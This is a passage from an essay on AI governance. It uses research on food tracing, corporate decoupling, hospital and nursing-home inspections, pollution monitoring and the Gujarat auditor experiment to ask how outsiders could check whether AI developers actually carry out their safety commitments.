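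The FDA's samples were a much more direct test of control than the audit, because they could reveal bacteria regardless of the farm's paperwork. The farm threw out some of the equipment and cleaned the rest, which then tested negative. Primus Labs and the FDA told the committee that retailers would now require auditors to take samples from the facilities they audited.

### The rule on lot codes

Congress ordered stronger tracing rules in the Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law a few months before the Jensen outbreak. The FDA issued the resulting Food Traceability Rule in November 2022 but is still not enforcing it.

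The rule applies to a list of foods that includes fresh cucumbers and soft cheese. According to the FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods*, businesses must supply their records within 24 hours of a request, or within another reasonable time that the agency accepts. The older rules already had a 24-hour limit. The important addition is a lot code, which a company usually assigns when it first packs the food. Every later business in the chain must record the code and may change it only when transforming the food, for example by processing or repacking it. The rule thus addresses the main weakness the Inspector General found.

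Companies were supposed to comply with the FDA's food traceability rule by 20 January 2026. In August 2025, the FDA's *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2025) proposed a 30-month delay. Congress then directed the agency not to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028 and to look for more flexible ways of tracking lots.

Tracing is hardest at distribution centres, where pallets can arrive with several lots on them and workers mix the lots further as they fill orders. Some centres say that they would have to scan every case. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on this problem, *Identifying Additional Flexibilities*, includes options to let a centre record a "reasonable range" of codes that a shipment might contain, or infer the most likely codes and list other possibilities. The FDA also plans to exempt certain restaurants and other small food businesses, according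 to *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* (Beach, 2026). It is accepting written comments until 6 December, according to *The food Traceability Rule has been law since 2022* (Marler, 2026).

Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, objects to loosening the lot-code requirement. In *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*, Marler (2026) argues that the codes are the only part of the rule that speeds up an investigation, and that flexibility would "keep the paperwork and lose the point". He has an interest in the outcome, but the Inspector General's exercise supports him on the value of the codes. A company that listed three possible lots could still answer within 24 hours and get the same drill results as before, but investigators would have three times as many lots to follow.

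The temporary funding law expires on 11 December 2026, and Congress must decide whether to repeat the current restriction. Marler writes that the FDA had already moved the compliance date by regulation, but the agency describes that extension only as a proposal, so it is unclear which date would apply if Congress dropped the restriction.

An outbreak in the summer of 2026 has made the delay of the traceability rule more controversial. Investigators linked the parasite Cyclospora to iceberg lettuce from central Mexico, which Taylor Farms de Mexico recalled (FDA, *Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses*, 2026). In September, QSR Web's *Cyclospora outbreak nears end* (2026) reported that at least 11,458 people had fallen ill; Marler, whose firm represents many of them, puts the number above 20,000. He says that tracing the lettuce took weeks and suspects that this was largely because lot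 codes were missing between the packer and the restaurants. The Safe Food Coalition has asked Congress to bring the rule into force sooner (Beach, *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule*, 2026).

### How much harm faster tracing prevents

A simplified calculation shows what better tracing can achieve. Suppose contaminated lettuce makes *r* people ill each day it is on sale. Officials need *D* days to notice the outbreak and suspect lettuce, *T* days to trace it and *R* days to remove it. The number of illnesses is then

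*r* × (*D* + *T* + *R*).

If a contaminated product causes 50 illnesses a day, and it takes 20 days to notice the outbreak, ten to trace the product and two to remove it, 1,600 people fall ill. Cutting the trace to one day prevents 450 of those illnesses, a large benefit, but 1,100 people would fall ill even if tracing took no time. Only preventing or reducing the contamination lowers *r*, the number of illnesses a day. Mock recalls don't measure how well a packer does that, so the packer with the fastest mock recalls in the industry could still be washing its lettuce in dirty water.

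### Which AI records are like tracing records

An AI developer's closest equivalent to tracing records would show where a model came from and where it went. If engineers discover a serious flaw in a filter, they need a list of every product and customer that depends on that version of it. If an agent misbehaves, they need to know which other agents run on the same model and which passwords or access keys those agents hold. To trace a dangerous answer back to its source, they might look for the version of the model, its instructions and the filter settings at the time. A timed drill makes sense for all of these searches.

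Such a drill could borrow the quantity check from the mock recall. An organizer might choose a filter version at random, ask which customers used it on a particular day, and compare the number of requests in the team's list with the number in the billing system. A large difference would mean the team had missed some requests.

Tracing is harder in other parts of AI. Many customers build their own products on a developer's model and sell them, so a developer that knows its direct customers has traced only one step forward. Training mixes text from a huge number of sources, much as a mill mixes grain, and engineers may know everything that went into a model without knowing which part caused a particular behaviour. A developer that hosts its own model can switch off a faulty version faster than a grocer can clear the shelves, but one that has published the weights cannot recall the copies people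 have downloaded.

Quickly finding a risk assessment or a report on safety tests usually does little to contain an incident that is already under way. The audit at Jensen Farms is therefore a closer parallel for these documents than timed product tracing.

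## Company policies adopted and not carried out: four studies of decoupling

A safety framework is partly a promise about what a company will do, such as testing each model before release or bringing in outside experts. Researchers in other fields have compared the policies organizations adopted with what they later did, sometimes over decades. Their findings suggest when a policy is likely to affect practice.

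### Executive pay and share buybacks

Between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, many large US companies adopted long-term incentive plans for their top executives. Under such a plan, executives receive shares or cash if the company meets set goals over three to six years. Investors wanted pay to depend more on results, and the plans appeared to give them that.

Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, examined 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades and found that many adopted a long-term incentive plan for their chief executive but made little or no use of it. This was most common at companies with powerful chief executives and at companies that had been performing badly. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans to align executives' interests with those of shareholders, while later adopters may have been seeking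 legitimacy. Using companies' proxy statements to shareholders, Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, found that companies had granted no shares under 54 percent of the plans.

The 2001 study was mainly about share buybacks. A company's board approves a plan to buy a certain number of its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders, and the share price usually rises on the news. Because the plan sets no dates for the purchases, managers can buy a few shares, or none, without clearly breaking a promise. An AI developer has the same freedom if it promises outside testing in its safety framework without setting a date.

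The sample covered 412 large and medium-sized companies, which adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. Westphal and Zajac found that, on average, companies bought 9 percent of the shares they could have bought under a plan in a given year after adopting it. Over the five years for which each plan was followed, that rate would add up to 45 percent of the announced shares, or 38 percent if each year's purchases reduce the number still available.

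The researchers measured a chief executive's power over the board by combining four facts: how long the executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after the executive, whether the executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies with more powerful chief executives carried out less of their buyback plans. So did companies whose directors also sat on the boards of other firms that had left buybacks unfinished, and companies that had earlier failed to use an incentive plan. Managers seem to have learned, from their own experience or other people's, that they could announce a policy without carrying it out.

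These effects are small. Companies bought an average of 9 percent of their available shares each year. According to the main model, a company one standard deviation above the average in executive power bought about 0.4 percentage points less. The model predicts a difference of 2 points between a company whose director-linked companies bought all of their announced shares and one whose linked companies bought none. The conditions help explain a pattern across hundreds of companies but would be a poor basis for judging any one of them.

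A company may also have good reasons to leave a buyback unfinished, such as a lawsuit, a price war or a promising research project that needs the cash. Westphal and Zajac controlled for cash flow, debt, size and performance, and argued that such surprises are unlikely to be more common at companies with powerful executives. Even so, their measure must count some sensible decisions as decoupling. An AI developer might similarly drop a promised test because its engineers have found a better one, so an outsider would need to know why the test was dropped.

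Companies with more of their stock held by pension funds, banks and other institutions carried out slightly less of their plans, although this association weakened in the fullest version of the model. Westphal and Zajac suggest that such investors may be more easily satisfied by a symbolic policy because they find it hard to sell their large stakes and care about the formal signs of good governance.

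Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, analysed more than 400 corporations over ten years and concluded that symbolic actions, such as adopting an incentive plan without using it, could raise share prices. These actions could also deter more substantial reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board. A well-publicized compliance drill could do similar harm if customers or lawmakers accepted it in place of a test of the safeguards.

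### Diversity programmes and the people responsible for them

The research on pay and buybacks compares policy with practice. *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) goes further and examines whether corporate diversity programmes had the result companies wanted, which was more women and black people in management. It therefore also concerns means–ends decoupling.

US employers above a certain size must report each year how many people they employ by race, sex and type of job. Kalev and colleagues obtained these reports for 1971 to 2002, then asked human resources managers at a random sample of private workplaces when each of seven programmes had started and stopped. They completed 833 interviews, a response rate of 67 percent, and had enough data to analyse 708 workplaces, with a median of 25 years of data per workplace.

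They compared each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a programme, so fixed differences between workplaces, such as industry or location, cannot explain the results. They measured the odds, on a logarithmic scale, that a manager belonged to a particular group. These odds are the group's share of management divided by everyone else's share, and they make small groups easier to study. Over the whole period, white women rose from 16 to 26 percent of managers in the average workplace, and black men from 1 to 3.1 percent. Black men gained far fewer percentage points, but their odds roughly tripled, while white women's odds nearly doubled.

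The broadest increases came after employers made particular people responsible for progress, through an affirmative action plan, a full-time diversity manager or department, or a committee drawn from across the company. An affirmative action plan sets yearly goals, and federal rules require employers to assign it to an official. Networking and mentoring programmes had modest effects. Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers did not lead to increases on their own. All four measures worked better where someone was responsible for the results.

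The weak results for training are a good example of means–ends decoupling. Of the workplaces that trained their managers, 70 percent made the sessions compulsory, and nearly all used live instructors. An inspector checking the attendance records would probably have found them in order. Despite these weak results, 39 percent of the workplaces studied had training by 2002, compared with 19 percent that had a diversity committee and 11 percent that had specialist staff.

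Psychologists had good reasons to expect more from training and ratings. They had shown that bias affects hiring, and in laboratory experiments people showed less bias when they knew someone would review their decisions. But Kalev told the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007) that people wrongly think the solution is "just to reverse the cause". A drill designer can make the same mistake by finding that poor records contributed to an accident and assuming that better records will prevent the next one.

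Kalev and colleagues use an idea from Max Weber to explain why it helps to make specific people responsible for diversity. Weber argued that executives who want to achieve a specialized goal should appoint specialists and give them authority. If diversity is everyone's job, managers with production and financial targets will tend to neglect it. A specialist or a committee can keep checking progress and press departments that fall behind.

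The study offers less evidence about how much authority these people need. Federal rules told government contractors to give the responsible official authority, resources and access to top management, and some programmes had stronger effects at contractors. But contractors were also under federal oversight, which could explain the difference. For the other employers, the researchers recorded whether a diversity manager or committee existed, but not how much power it had.

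Comparing a workplace with itself does not rule out every other explanation. A new chief executive who cared about diversity might have both appointed a diversity manager and promoted more women, and the comparison would then wrongly attribute those promotions to the appointment. The federal reports also put all managers above first-line supervisors in one category, so an increase may have occurred only in the lowest ranks of management.

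The researchers also tested for two other possible errors. Some employers might have relabelled ordinary jobs as management to improve their federal reports, much as an AI developer could relabel a failed test. Removing the few workplaces with sudden jumps in their reported figures did not change the results. Human resources managers might also have misremembered the start dates of programmes from the 1970s, but the findings held when the researchers used only the years from 1990.

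Kalev and Dobbin's later work, *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, followed more than 800 firms over three decades and found that "paper" policies often had adverse effects. Taskforces, mentoring and recruitment programmes led by managers were very effective. This suggests that the people who make everyday decisions need to take part.

These findings conflict less than they seem to with Power's warning about departments that exist to manage audits, because a diversity manager whose task is to change who gets promoted has a different job from one who only prepares the annual federal report. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a named person who is responsible for whether the pathogen filter works and can delay a release if it doesn't. A document-retrieval drill can produce that person's name and job description, but to learn whether the authority is real, an inspector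 would have to ask what happened the last time the person tried to delay a release.

### Promises to police air pollution

Apart from the federal contractors, employers in the diversity study were accountable mainly to themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied promises that companies made to a regulator. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency offered these facilities reduced penalties if they looked for their own violations, reported them promptly, fixed them and took steps to prevent more. Short and Toffel treated participation as a commitment to self-regulation and asked when facilities honoured it.

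Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to if they had joined without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep it.

In an earlier paper, quoted in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), the two researchers report that facilities that committed to police themselves had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The evidence was strong for facilities with clean records, but the researchers found no evidence of improvement at those with worse records.

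A regulator therefore has to judge a company's promise by its compliance record. A commitment from a company that has usually obeyed the law may well lead to better performance, but one from a habitual offender should carry little weight, even though the offender's performance matters more to the public. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

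The study tested only whether facilities kept a promise to regulate themselves, so its finding about threats doesn't mean that penalties are useless. *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky's article on the study, quotes another expert who says that ample data link "big sticks" to better compliance in general. Short and Toffel's explanation is that companies sometimes regulate themselves because they think it is right, and that an explicit threat can weaken this motive. A simpler possibility is that a facility under threat joins the programme to placate the regulator and loses interest once the threat has passed.

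The earlier paper also found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that had promised to police themselves. This saves inspectors' time and may be reasonable for a reliable company. But if close surveillance helps make companies keep their promises, reducing it in return for a promise could undo the benefit. An AI regulator would run the same risk if it inspected a developer less often because the developer held regular compliance drills.

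The American findings are best read as correlations that fit a plausible explanation, because regulators do not choose whom to watch or threaten at random, and companies chose whether to join. Heavily inspected facilities may have differed from others in ways the data did not capture, such as size or how well their managers understood the law. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives firmer evidence about outside checks, because researchers assigned auditors to polluting plants at random.

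### A budgeting procedure that became real

Decoupling can also end from within. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) is a case study of a government agency in a post-communist country that came under outside pressure to adopt a more formal budgeting procedure. The agency's leaders, who objected to the ideas behind the procedure, adopted it on paper but kept dividing the money as before.

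The agency hired specialists to operate the procedure and make the display convincing. These specialists believed in the procedure and produced the required analyses even while the leaders ignored their work. As they grew in number and influence, their analyses began to affect how the agency allocated its money, and in time the procedure that the leaders had adopted for show governed real decisions, a change known as recoupling. Tilcsik argues that decoupling helped to bring about its own end, because the agency could not keep up the display without hiring people who took it seriously.

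The study can explain how the change happened in a way that large samples cannot, but it covers only one agency. The whole country was changing, and the older officials might have lost influence even without the new specialists. We also cannot learn from one case of recoupling how many other agencies adopted a similar procedure and ignored it for good. The study is about whether officials followed the procedure, and it does not establish that the agency then spent its money better. A gap between means and ends could therefore have remained after the gap between policy and practice closed.

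### Early decoupling as a stage on the way to change

Tilcsik's case supports an argument for compliance drills that look empty at first. A new policy almost always comes before the skills, staff and habits needed to carry it out. The agency's budgeting procedure had no effect early on, and an observer visiting then might have wrongly concluded that it never would. On this view, an AI developer whose first inspection rehearsal is mostly for show may still be building something useful, and harsh criticism could persuade it to abandon the effort.

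In the buyback study, by contrast, companies that had failed to carry out an incentive plan were more likely to leave a later buyback unfinished, and the effect was stronger where the chief executive was powerful. Westphal and Zajac suggest that decoupling can become a routine that a company applies to one policy after another.

A likely reason for the difference is that announcing a buyback takes a board vote and a press release, and nobody's job depends on completing it. The budgeting procedure required staff, and once the agency had hired people who knew how to run it and thought it was right, they advocated for it inside the organization. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it draws on studies of very different organizations, but it is a reason to ask whom a company hired to carry out a new policy and whether those people have gained influence since.

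The kind of specialist a developer hires also matters. A developer that hires archivists and lawyers for its document-retrieval drills may end up with excellent records, because that is what they know how to improve. People who attack safeguards for a living are more likely to press for a say in releases. But belief in a procedure can also be harmful. Staff who trust a weak test may defend it against evidence that it misses the real danger, and recoupling would then make the company follow the wrong procedure more faithfully.

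Patience with a ceremonial policy also does more harm in some fields than in others. While the agency's leaders ignored the new procedure, the main harm was presumably some badly spent money. In a similar period, an AI developer could release several models, each with a safeguard that nobody had properly tested. It would be reasonable to give a company time to improve its paperwork, but not to let it release a dangerous model in the meantime.

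### How far the findings carry to AI developers

Together, the studies suggest that a policy is more likely to affect practice if a named person is responsible for it and has authority, if outsiders watch closely, and if the staff who run it believe in it. Assigned responsibility has the best support, from hundreds of workplaces, each compared with itself over many years. The evidence for close outside scrutiny comes from a large sample of facilities, but regulators had chosen which ones to watch. The evidence for staff belief comes mainly from one agency. None of the researchers assigned the conditions at random, so an AI developer that appoints a safety officer to look like the successful companies may not get the same result.

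AI developers also differ from these organizations in how easily outsiders can check their results, which could weaken the lessons. Employers reported the make-up of their workforce on a standard form every year, and shareholders could look up how many shares a company had bought back. Regulators and researchers could therefore compare promises with results without relying on the company's own account of its success. The public has no comparable series of figures on how well AI safeguards work, so a developer can more easily leave a policy unused, and a conscientious one has more trouble proving that it carried its policy out.

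The measure from the buyback study could still be useful. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires eight checks before every release, and the company releases six models in a year, for a total of 48 promised checks. If reliable records show that staff completed 36 before release, the company carried out 75 percent of its policy, and an inspector can ask who decided to skip the other 12 and why. If most of the missing checks belong to two releases that were running late, the people responsible for safety probably lacked the authority to delay those releases.

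## Inspection timing and the choice of auditor: hospitals, nursing homes and polluting plants

To compare a company's promises with its results, an outsider needs results that somebody measured honestly on an ordinary day. Results from a company's own compliance drill may be neither honestly measured nor typical, because the company picks the judges and the date. Researchers have measured how US hospitals and nursing homes change while inspectors are present, and how a published monitoring calendar affects the air in US counties. In India, economists and a state regulator stopped a group of polluting factories from choosing their own auditors and recorded what happened.

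### Hospital deaths during inspection weeks

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects them without warning. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, examined whether patients are less likely to die if they are admitted while inspectors are there. They studied patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. They compared patients admitted during the week of each visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. The two groups had similar characteristics, reasons for admission and procedures.

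Of patients admitted to hospital in inspection weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the estimated gap was 0.12 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). That is one fewer death for about every 830 admissions, or roughly 290 fewer among the 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks. At major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41 to 5.93 percent in inspection weeks. The adjusted difference there was 0.38 points, or one fewer death for about every 260 admissions.

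The effect is small, and its size is uncertain because both confidence intervals come close to zero. To test whether chance could explain it, the researchers randomly shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times. The real fall in deaths was larger than 99.5 percent of the changes around the shuffled dates, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

It is less clear what the staff did differently. The researchers found no significant change in length of stay, *Clostridium difficile* infections, deaths after cardiac arrest or two standard measures of patient safety. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, an article for Harvard Medical School, that the effect did not seem to come from anything the inspectors focus on, and that the researchers suspect clinicians were more alert in general. Barnett compared the effect to the way traffic slows when drivers see a police officer, according to Harvard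 T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Patients’ chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections*. Greater alertness is a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not measure it.

The Joint Commission responded that hospitals should examine what they do differently in inspection weeks and try to do it all year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*. This advice is hard to follow because no one knows what the difference is.

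An unannounced inspection keeps a hospital from preparing for weeks, but staff can still behave differently because they know someone is watching, which is called an observation effect. Staff at an AI developer will probably also take more care once mock inspectors arrive for an unannounced rehearsal than they did the day before.

### Extra nurses until the inspectors leave

The change is easier to see in US nursing homes. Inspectors visit each home about once a year, and for a long time the government's staffing figures came from the homes themselves and covered only a short period around the visit. Since 2016 the government has collected daily payroll data instead. According to Physician's Weekly (2019), Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski analysed a year of this data, from April 2017 to March 2018, for more than 15,000 homes.

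The payroll data showed lower staffing than the old figures. In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), Grabowski gives two likely reasons: the homes had reported the old figures themselves, and staffing was "abnormally high around the time of the inspection". Staffing returned to normal after the inspectors left. Over the whole year, 54 percent of homes met the staffing level the government expected of them less than a fifth of the time.

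Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, measured the increase with payroll data from 2017 to 2019. They compared each home near an inspection with the same home on days far from one, adjusting for the month and the day of the week. On the day of the largest response, usually the day before the inspection ended, nurses worked 8.0 percent more hours than normal and nurse assistants 3.4 percent more. Homes also admitted 9 percent fewer residents that day. Around the inspection, they temporarily discharged up to 4 percent more residents than usual. Nearly all of the additional discharges were residents who went to a hospital and then returned to the same home. Both changes leave more staff for each resident. The day after the inspection, staff hours fell slightly below normal.

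Some of these changes may be innocent, because dealing with inspectors takes staff time. That could account for part of the extra work and might lead a busy home to put off new admissions, but it would not explain why more residents went to hospital and returned within two weeks.

Inspectors must arrive unannounced, but nursing homes can make a good guess at when they will come. An inspection must take place within 15 months of the last one, and the average interval across a state must not exceed 12 months, so a home that has gone 14 months without a visit can expect one soon. Chen and Dillender could not establish how many homes prepared in advance, because the government has no reliable record of when inspections start. But they found that temporary discharges peaked earlier than staffing, which hints that some homes did prepare.

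The inspection ratings still contained useful information. Patients tend to choose a home near where they live, so Chen and Dillender used distance to separate the effect of a home from the health of the people who choose it. Staying in a home with a rating above its state's median lowered the risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 percent. The difference was greater among homes that changed their staffing less for the inspection.

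A little algebra explains how a misleading inspection can still rank homes correctly. Let *q* be a home's ordinary quality and *b* the temporary boost while inspectors are there, so that the inspectors see *q* + *b*. Home A will look better than home B if

*q*(A) + *b*(A) > *q*(B) + *b*(B).

If the two boosts are equal, the better home still gets the better rating. The order reverses only if the worse home's boost exceeds the better home's by more than the real difference in quality. Homes with poor earlier ratings did add more staff hours, which narrows the visible gap but evidently doesn't reverse the order on average.

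Inspectors who visited several AI developers in the same way might also learn which was best. But a regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know *q* itself, since even the best developer's safeguards may be too weak. The boost doesn't cancel out when a single company is measured against a fixed standard.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied air monitoring that followed a public schedule. Under the Clean Air Act, US counties must keep fine particles in the air below legal limits. Many monitors run only every sixth day, because running one daily costs about twice as much, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the calendar for the coming year. Zou used satellite data to estimate particle pollution around 1,193 of these sites on all days from 2001 to 2013, and found that it was 1.6 percent higher on days when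 the monitors were off.

Few natural causes follow a six-day cycle. Zou found no gap around sites that measured pollution every day, or around monitors for hazardous pollutants with no legal limit, although most of those monitors followed the same six-day calendar. When a monitor closed permanently, the gap around it disappeared because pollution rose on the days it would have run and hardly changed on the others. So polluters had been cutting emissions on monitored days rather than moving them to other days.

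The gap was much larger than average, at more than 7 percent, after a month in which a county's fine-particle level had exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time. It was close to zero after months of clean air.

Suppose pollution in a county near the limit was 7 percent higher on unmonitored days all year. For every 100 units on a monitored day, the county would have 107 on each of the five unmonitored days, an average of 105.8. If the county's true average was 15.5 micrograms, the monitor would record about 14.6, and the county would appear to meet the limit of 15.

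Zou's evidence on who was responsible is weaker. The EPA penalizes counties and states as well as factories, so local officials have a motive. They can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and these were 10 percent more likely to begin on monitored days. But that increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou examined. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many manufacturers of wood products, which often run well below capacity and could more easily reschedule their work. Zou has no direct evidence, however, that factory managers planned around the monitoring schedule.

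A local agency that runs its own pollution monitors can also switch them off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas where groups of them showed a pattern consistent with strategic shutdowns. An examiner at an AI developer should likewise ask what else was happening during any hours missing from a log.

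### What a temporary improvement reveals

A temporary improvement is evidence that an organization can do better than it usually does. The nursing homes could find more nurses, at least for a few days, and the hospitals could apparently keep a few more patients alive without new equipment. If an AI developer's staff respond to every safety alert within ten minutes during a drill, they have shown that they have the tools and skill to do so. If they normally take six hours, a manager can rule out some explanations, such as broken software, and look at workloads and priorities instead.

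The drill result nevertheless overstates ordinary performance, and measuring by how much requires data from unwatched days. Zou used satellite data for this, and Chen and Dillender used payroll data. An AI developer could use an automatic record of every alert and reply over the past quarter, kept where the response team cannot edit it. If the median reply took ten minutes in the drill and six hours in the record, the six-hour figure describes the protection the public gets.

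The boost from advance notice matters more for some duties than for others. It is less misleading in an emergency exercise, because people will also be alert and trying hard in a real emergency. An exercise can still mislead if the organizer always holds it on a Tuesday morning, when all the experts are at work. Advance warning causes further problems in tests of security. For routine duties, such as reviewing an agent's actions every day, doing the task once on an announced date is almost no evidence that people do it regularly.

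Zou considers random dates as a remedy but doubts that officials could keep the schedule secret. More frequent measurement may work better, since it is harder to stage good behavior every week than once a year. Around sites that took measurements every third day, the gap between monitored and unmonitored days was less than 0.3 percent and not statistically significant. However, the EPA did not assign the frequencies at random, so other differences between sites could explain this result, and Zou found signs of gaming at some of these sites too.

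### Auditors who depended on the plants

Even a well-timed inspection is of little use if the inspector has a reason to report false measurements. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules required auditors to have technical qualifications, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be decertified for filing inaccurate reports.

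But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, redesigned the system with the regulator and tested it for two years on all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

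1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points.
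4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

A plant that cannot dismiss its auditor loses its easiest way to get a lenient report, but it could still offer a bribe, and an auditor with a guaranteed fee could invent the numbers without visiting. Back-checks make both risky. If each visit has an independent one-in-five chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents the results of ten visits has an 89 percent chance that someone will repeat at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

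### Too many readings just below the limit

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the engineering colleges take readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors that they might. They could then compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. The clearest example is particulate matter in chimney gases, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table gives the share of readings between 75 and 100 percent of this limit.

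| Source of the readings | Plants under the old rules | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7 percent of particulate readings as above the limit, while the back-checks found 59 percent above it. Someone inventing a reading would have good reason to choose one just below the limit, because it would pass without looking suspiciously low.

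A cluster like this can have honest causes. Cleaning up costs money, so a plant may do just enough to meet the limit. Or the regulator may have set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. In both cases, actual pollution levels would also cluster below the limit, but the back-checks found that they did not.

Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so another possible explanation is that plants ran their filters on the day of the audit and switched them off before the back-check, as Zou's polluters seem to have done. This could account for part of the difference but probably not most of it, because auditors still arranged their visits in advance under the new rules, and the difference was much smaller then. The back-checks also found more very clean readings than the auditors reported, which a special effort on audit day cannot explain. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing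 down a number just below the limit was cheaper than properly measuring a very low one.

An AI developer's results could cluster in the same way. Its document-retrieval drills might keep finishing in 28 or 29 minutes against a thirty-minute limit, or model after model might score slightly below the level of dangerous ability at which the safety framework requires stronger safeguards. A single result near a limit means nothing, and a long run of them is only a reason to look further, because people often work until a deadline and engineers often stop improving a system once it passes the test. To find the cause, someone independent has to check the reported drill times, perhaps against the document system's own access log, or repeat the model tests.

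### More honest reports and less pollution

Under the old rules, 29 percent of the auditors' readings across all the pollutants falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules reduced such readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some false readings continued, as the auditors' remaining cluster of particulate readings shows.

Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. An auditor's good reputation should therefore give outsiders only limited reassurance about the company it examines, because the same firm may report honestly under one arrangement and dishonestly under another.

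The plants also became cleaner. When the researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

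The likely explanation is that the regulator responded much more severely to large violations. It issued a closure warning or cut power in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70 percent of cases when pollution was above ten times the limit. The plants that cleaned up were those most at risk of these penalties if their pollution was reported honestly. Honest drills at AI developers would probably have a similarly uneven effect. A bad result can lead to a stronger safeguard if it delays a release, but may change very little if the developer only files it.

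Chen and Dillender found something similar when they studied 14 kinds of citation that inspectors issue to nursing homes that break quality standards. Some led to lasting improvements in the care that inspectors had criticized, but those with vaguer criteria and smaller fines had little effect.

### Limits of the Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the second year, just as the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. But this comparison is between years and was not randomized. Nobody knows what would happen if the only change were to assign auditors at random, or if plants still chose their auditors but the auditors' work was back-checked.

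Each year, about 30 percent of the plants submitted no audit report. Correcting for this statistically did not change the main findings on reporting, and the researchers measured final pollution levels at plants whether or not they had submitted reports. The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, plants and auditors might find ways to influence the people doing the back-checks.

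The same package might not work elsewhere. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, and the back-checkers could measure the same pollutants with the same standard equipment as the auditors.

### When the company chooses the date, the examiner and the questions

Each choice gives an AI developer a different way to get a better result, even unintentionally. If it chooses the date, it can hold the drill when the right people are in and the files are tidy. An organizer outside the team could instead pick the date at random and tell nobody until that morning. The hospital study suggests that staff would still behave somewhat differently while being observed, so the company should publish figures from ordinary days alongside the drill result.

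An examiner chosen and paid by the company is in the same position as Gujarat's old auditors. This is true of an outside firm that hopes for another contract, and perhaps even more so of an employee whose manager runs the team being examined. A closer copy of the experiment would have developers pay into a common fund. A regulator or another independent body would then assign examiners at random for a fixed fee and send a second team, unannounced, to repeat some of their work.

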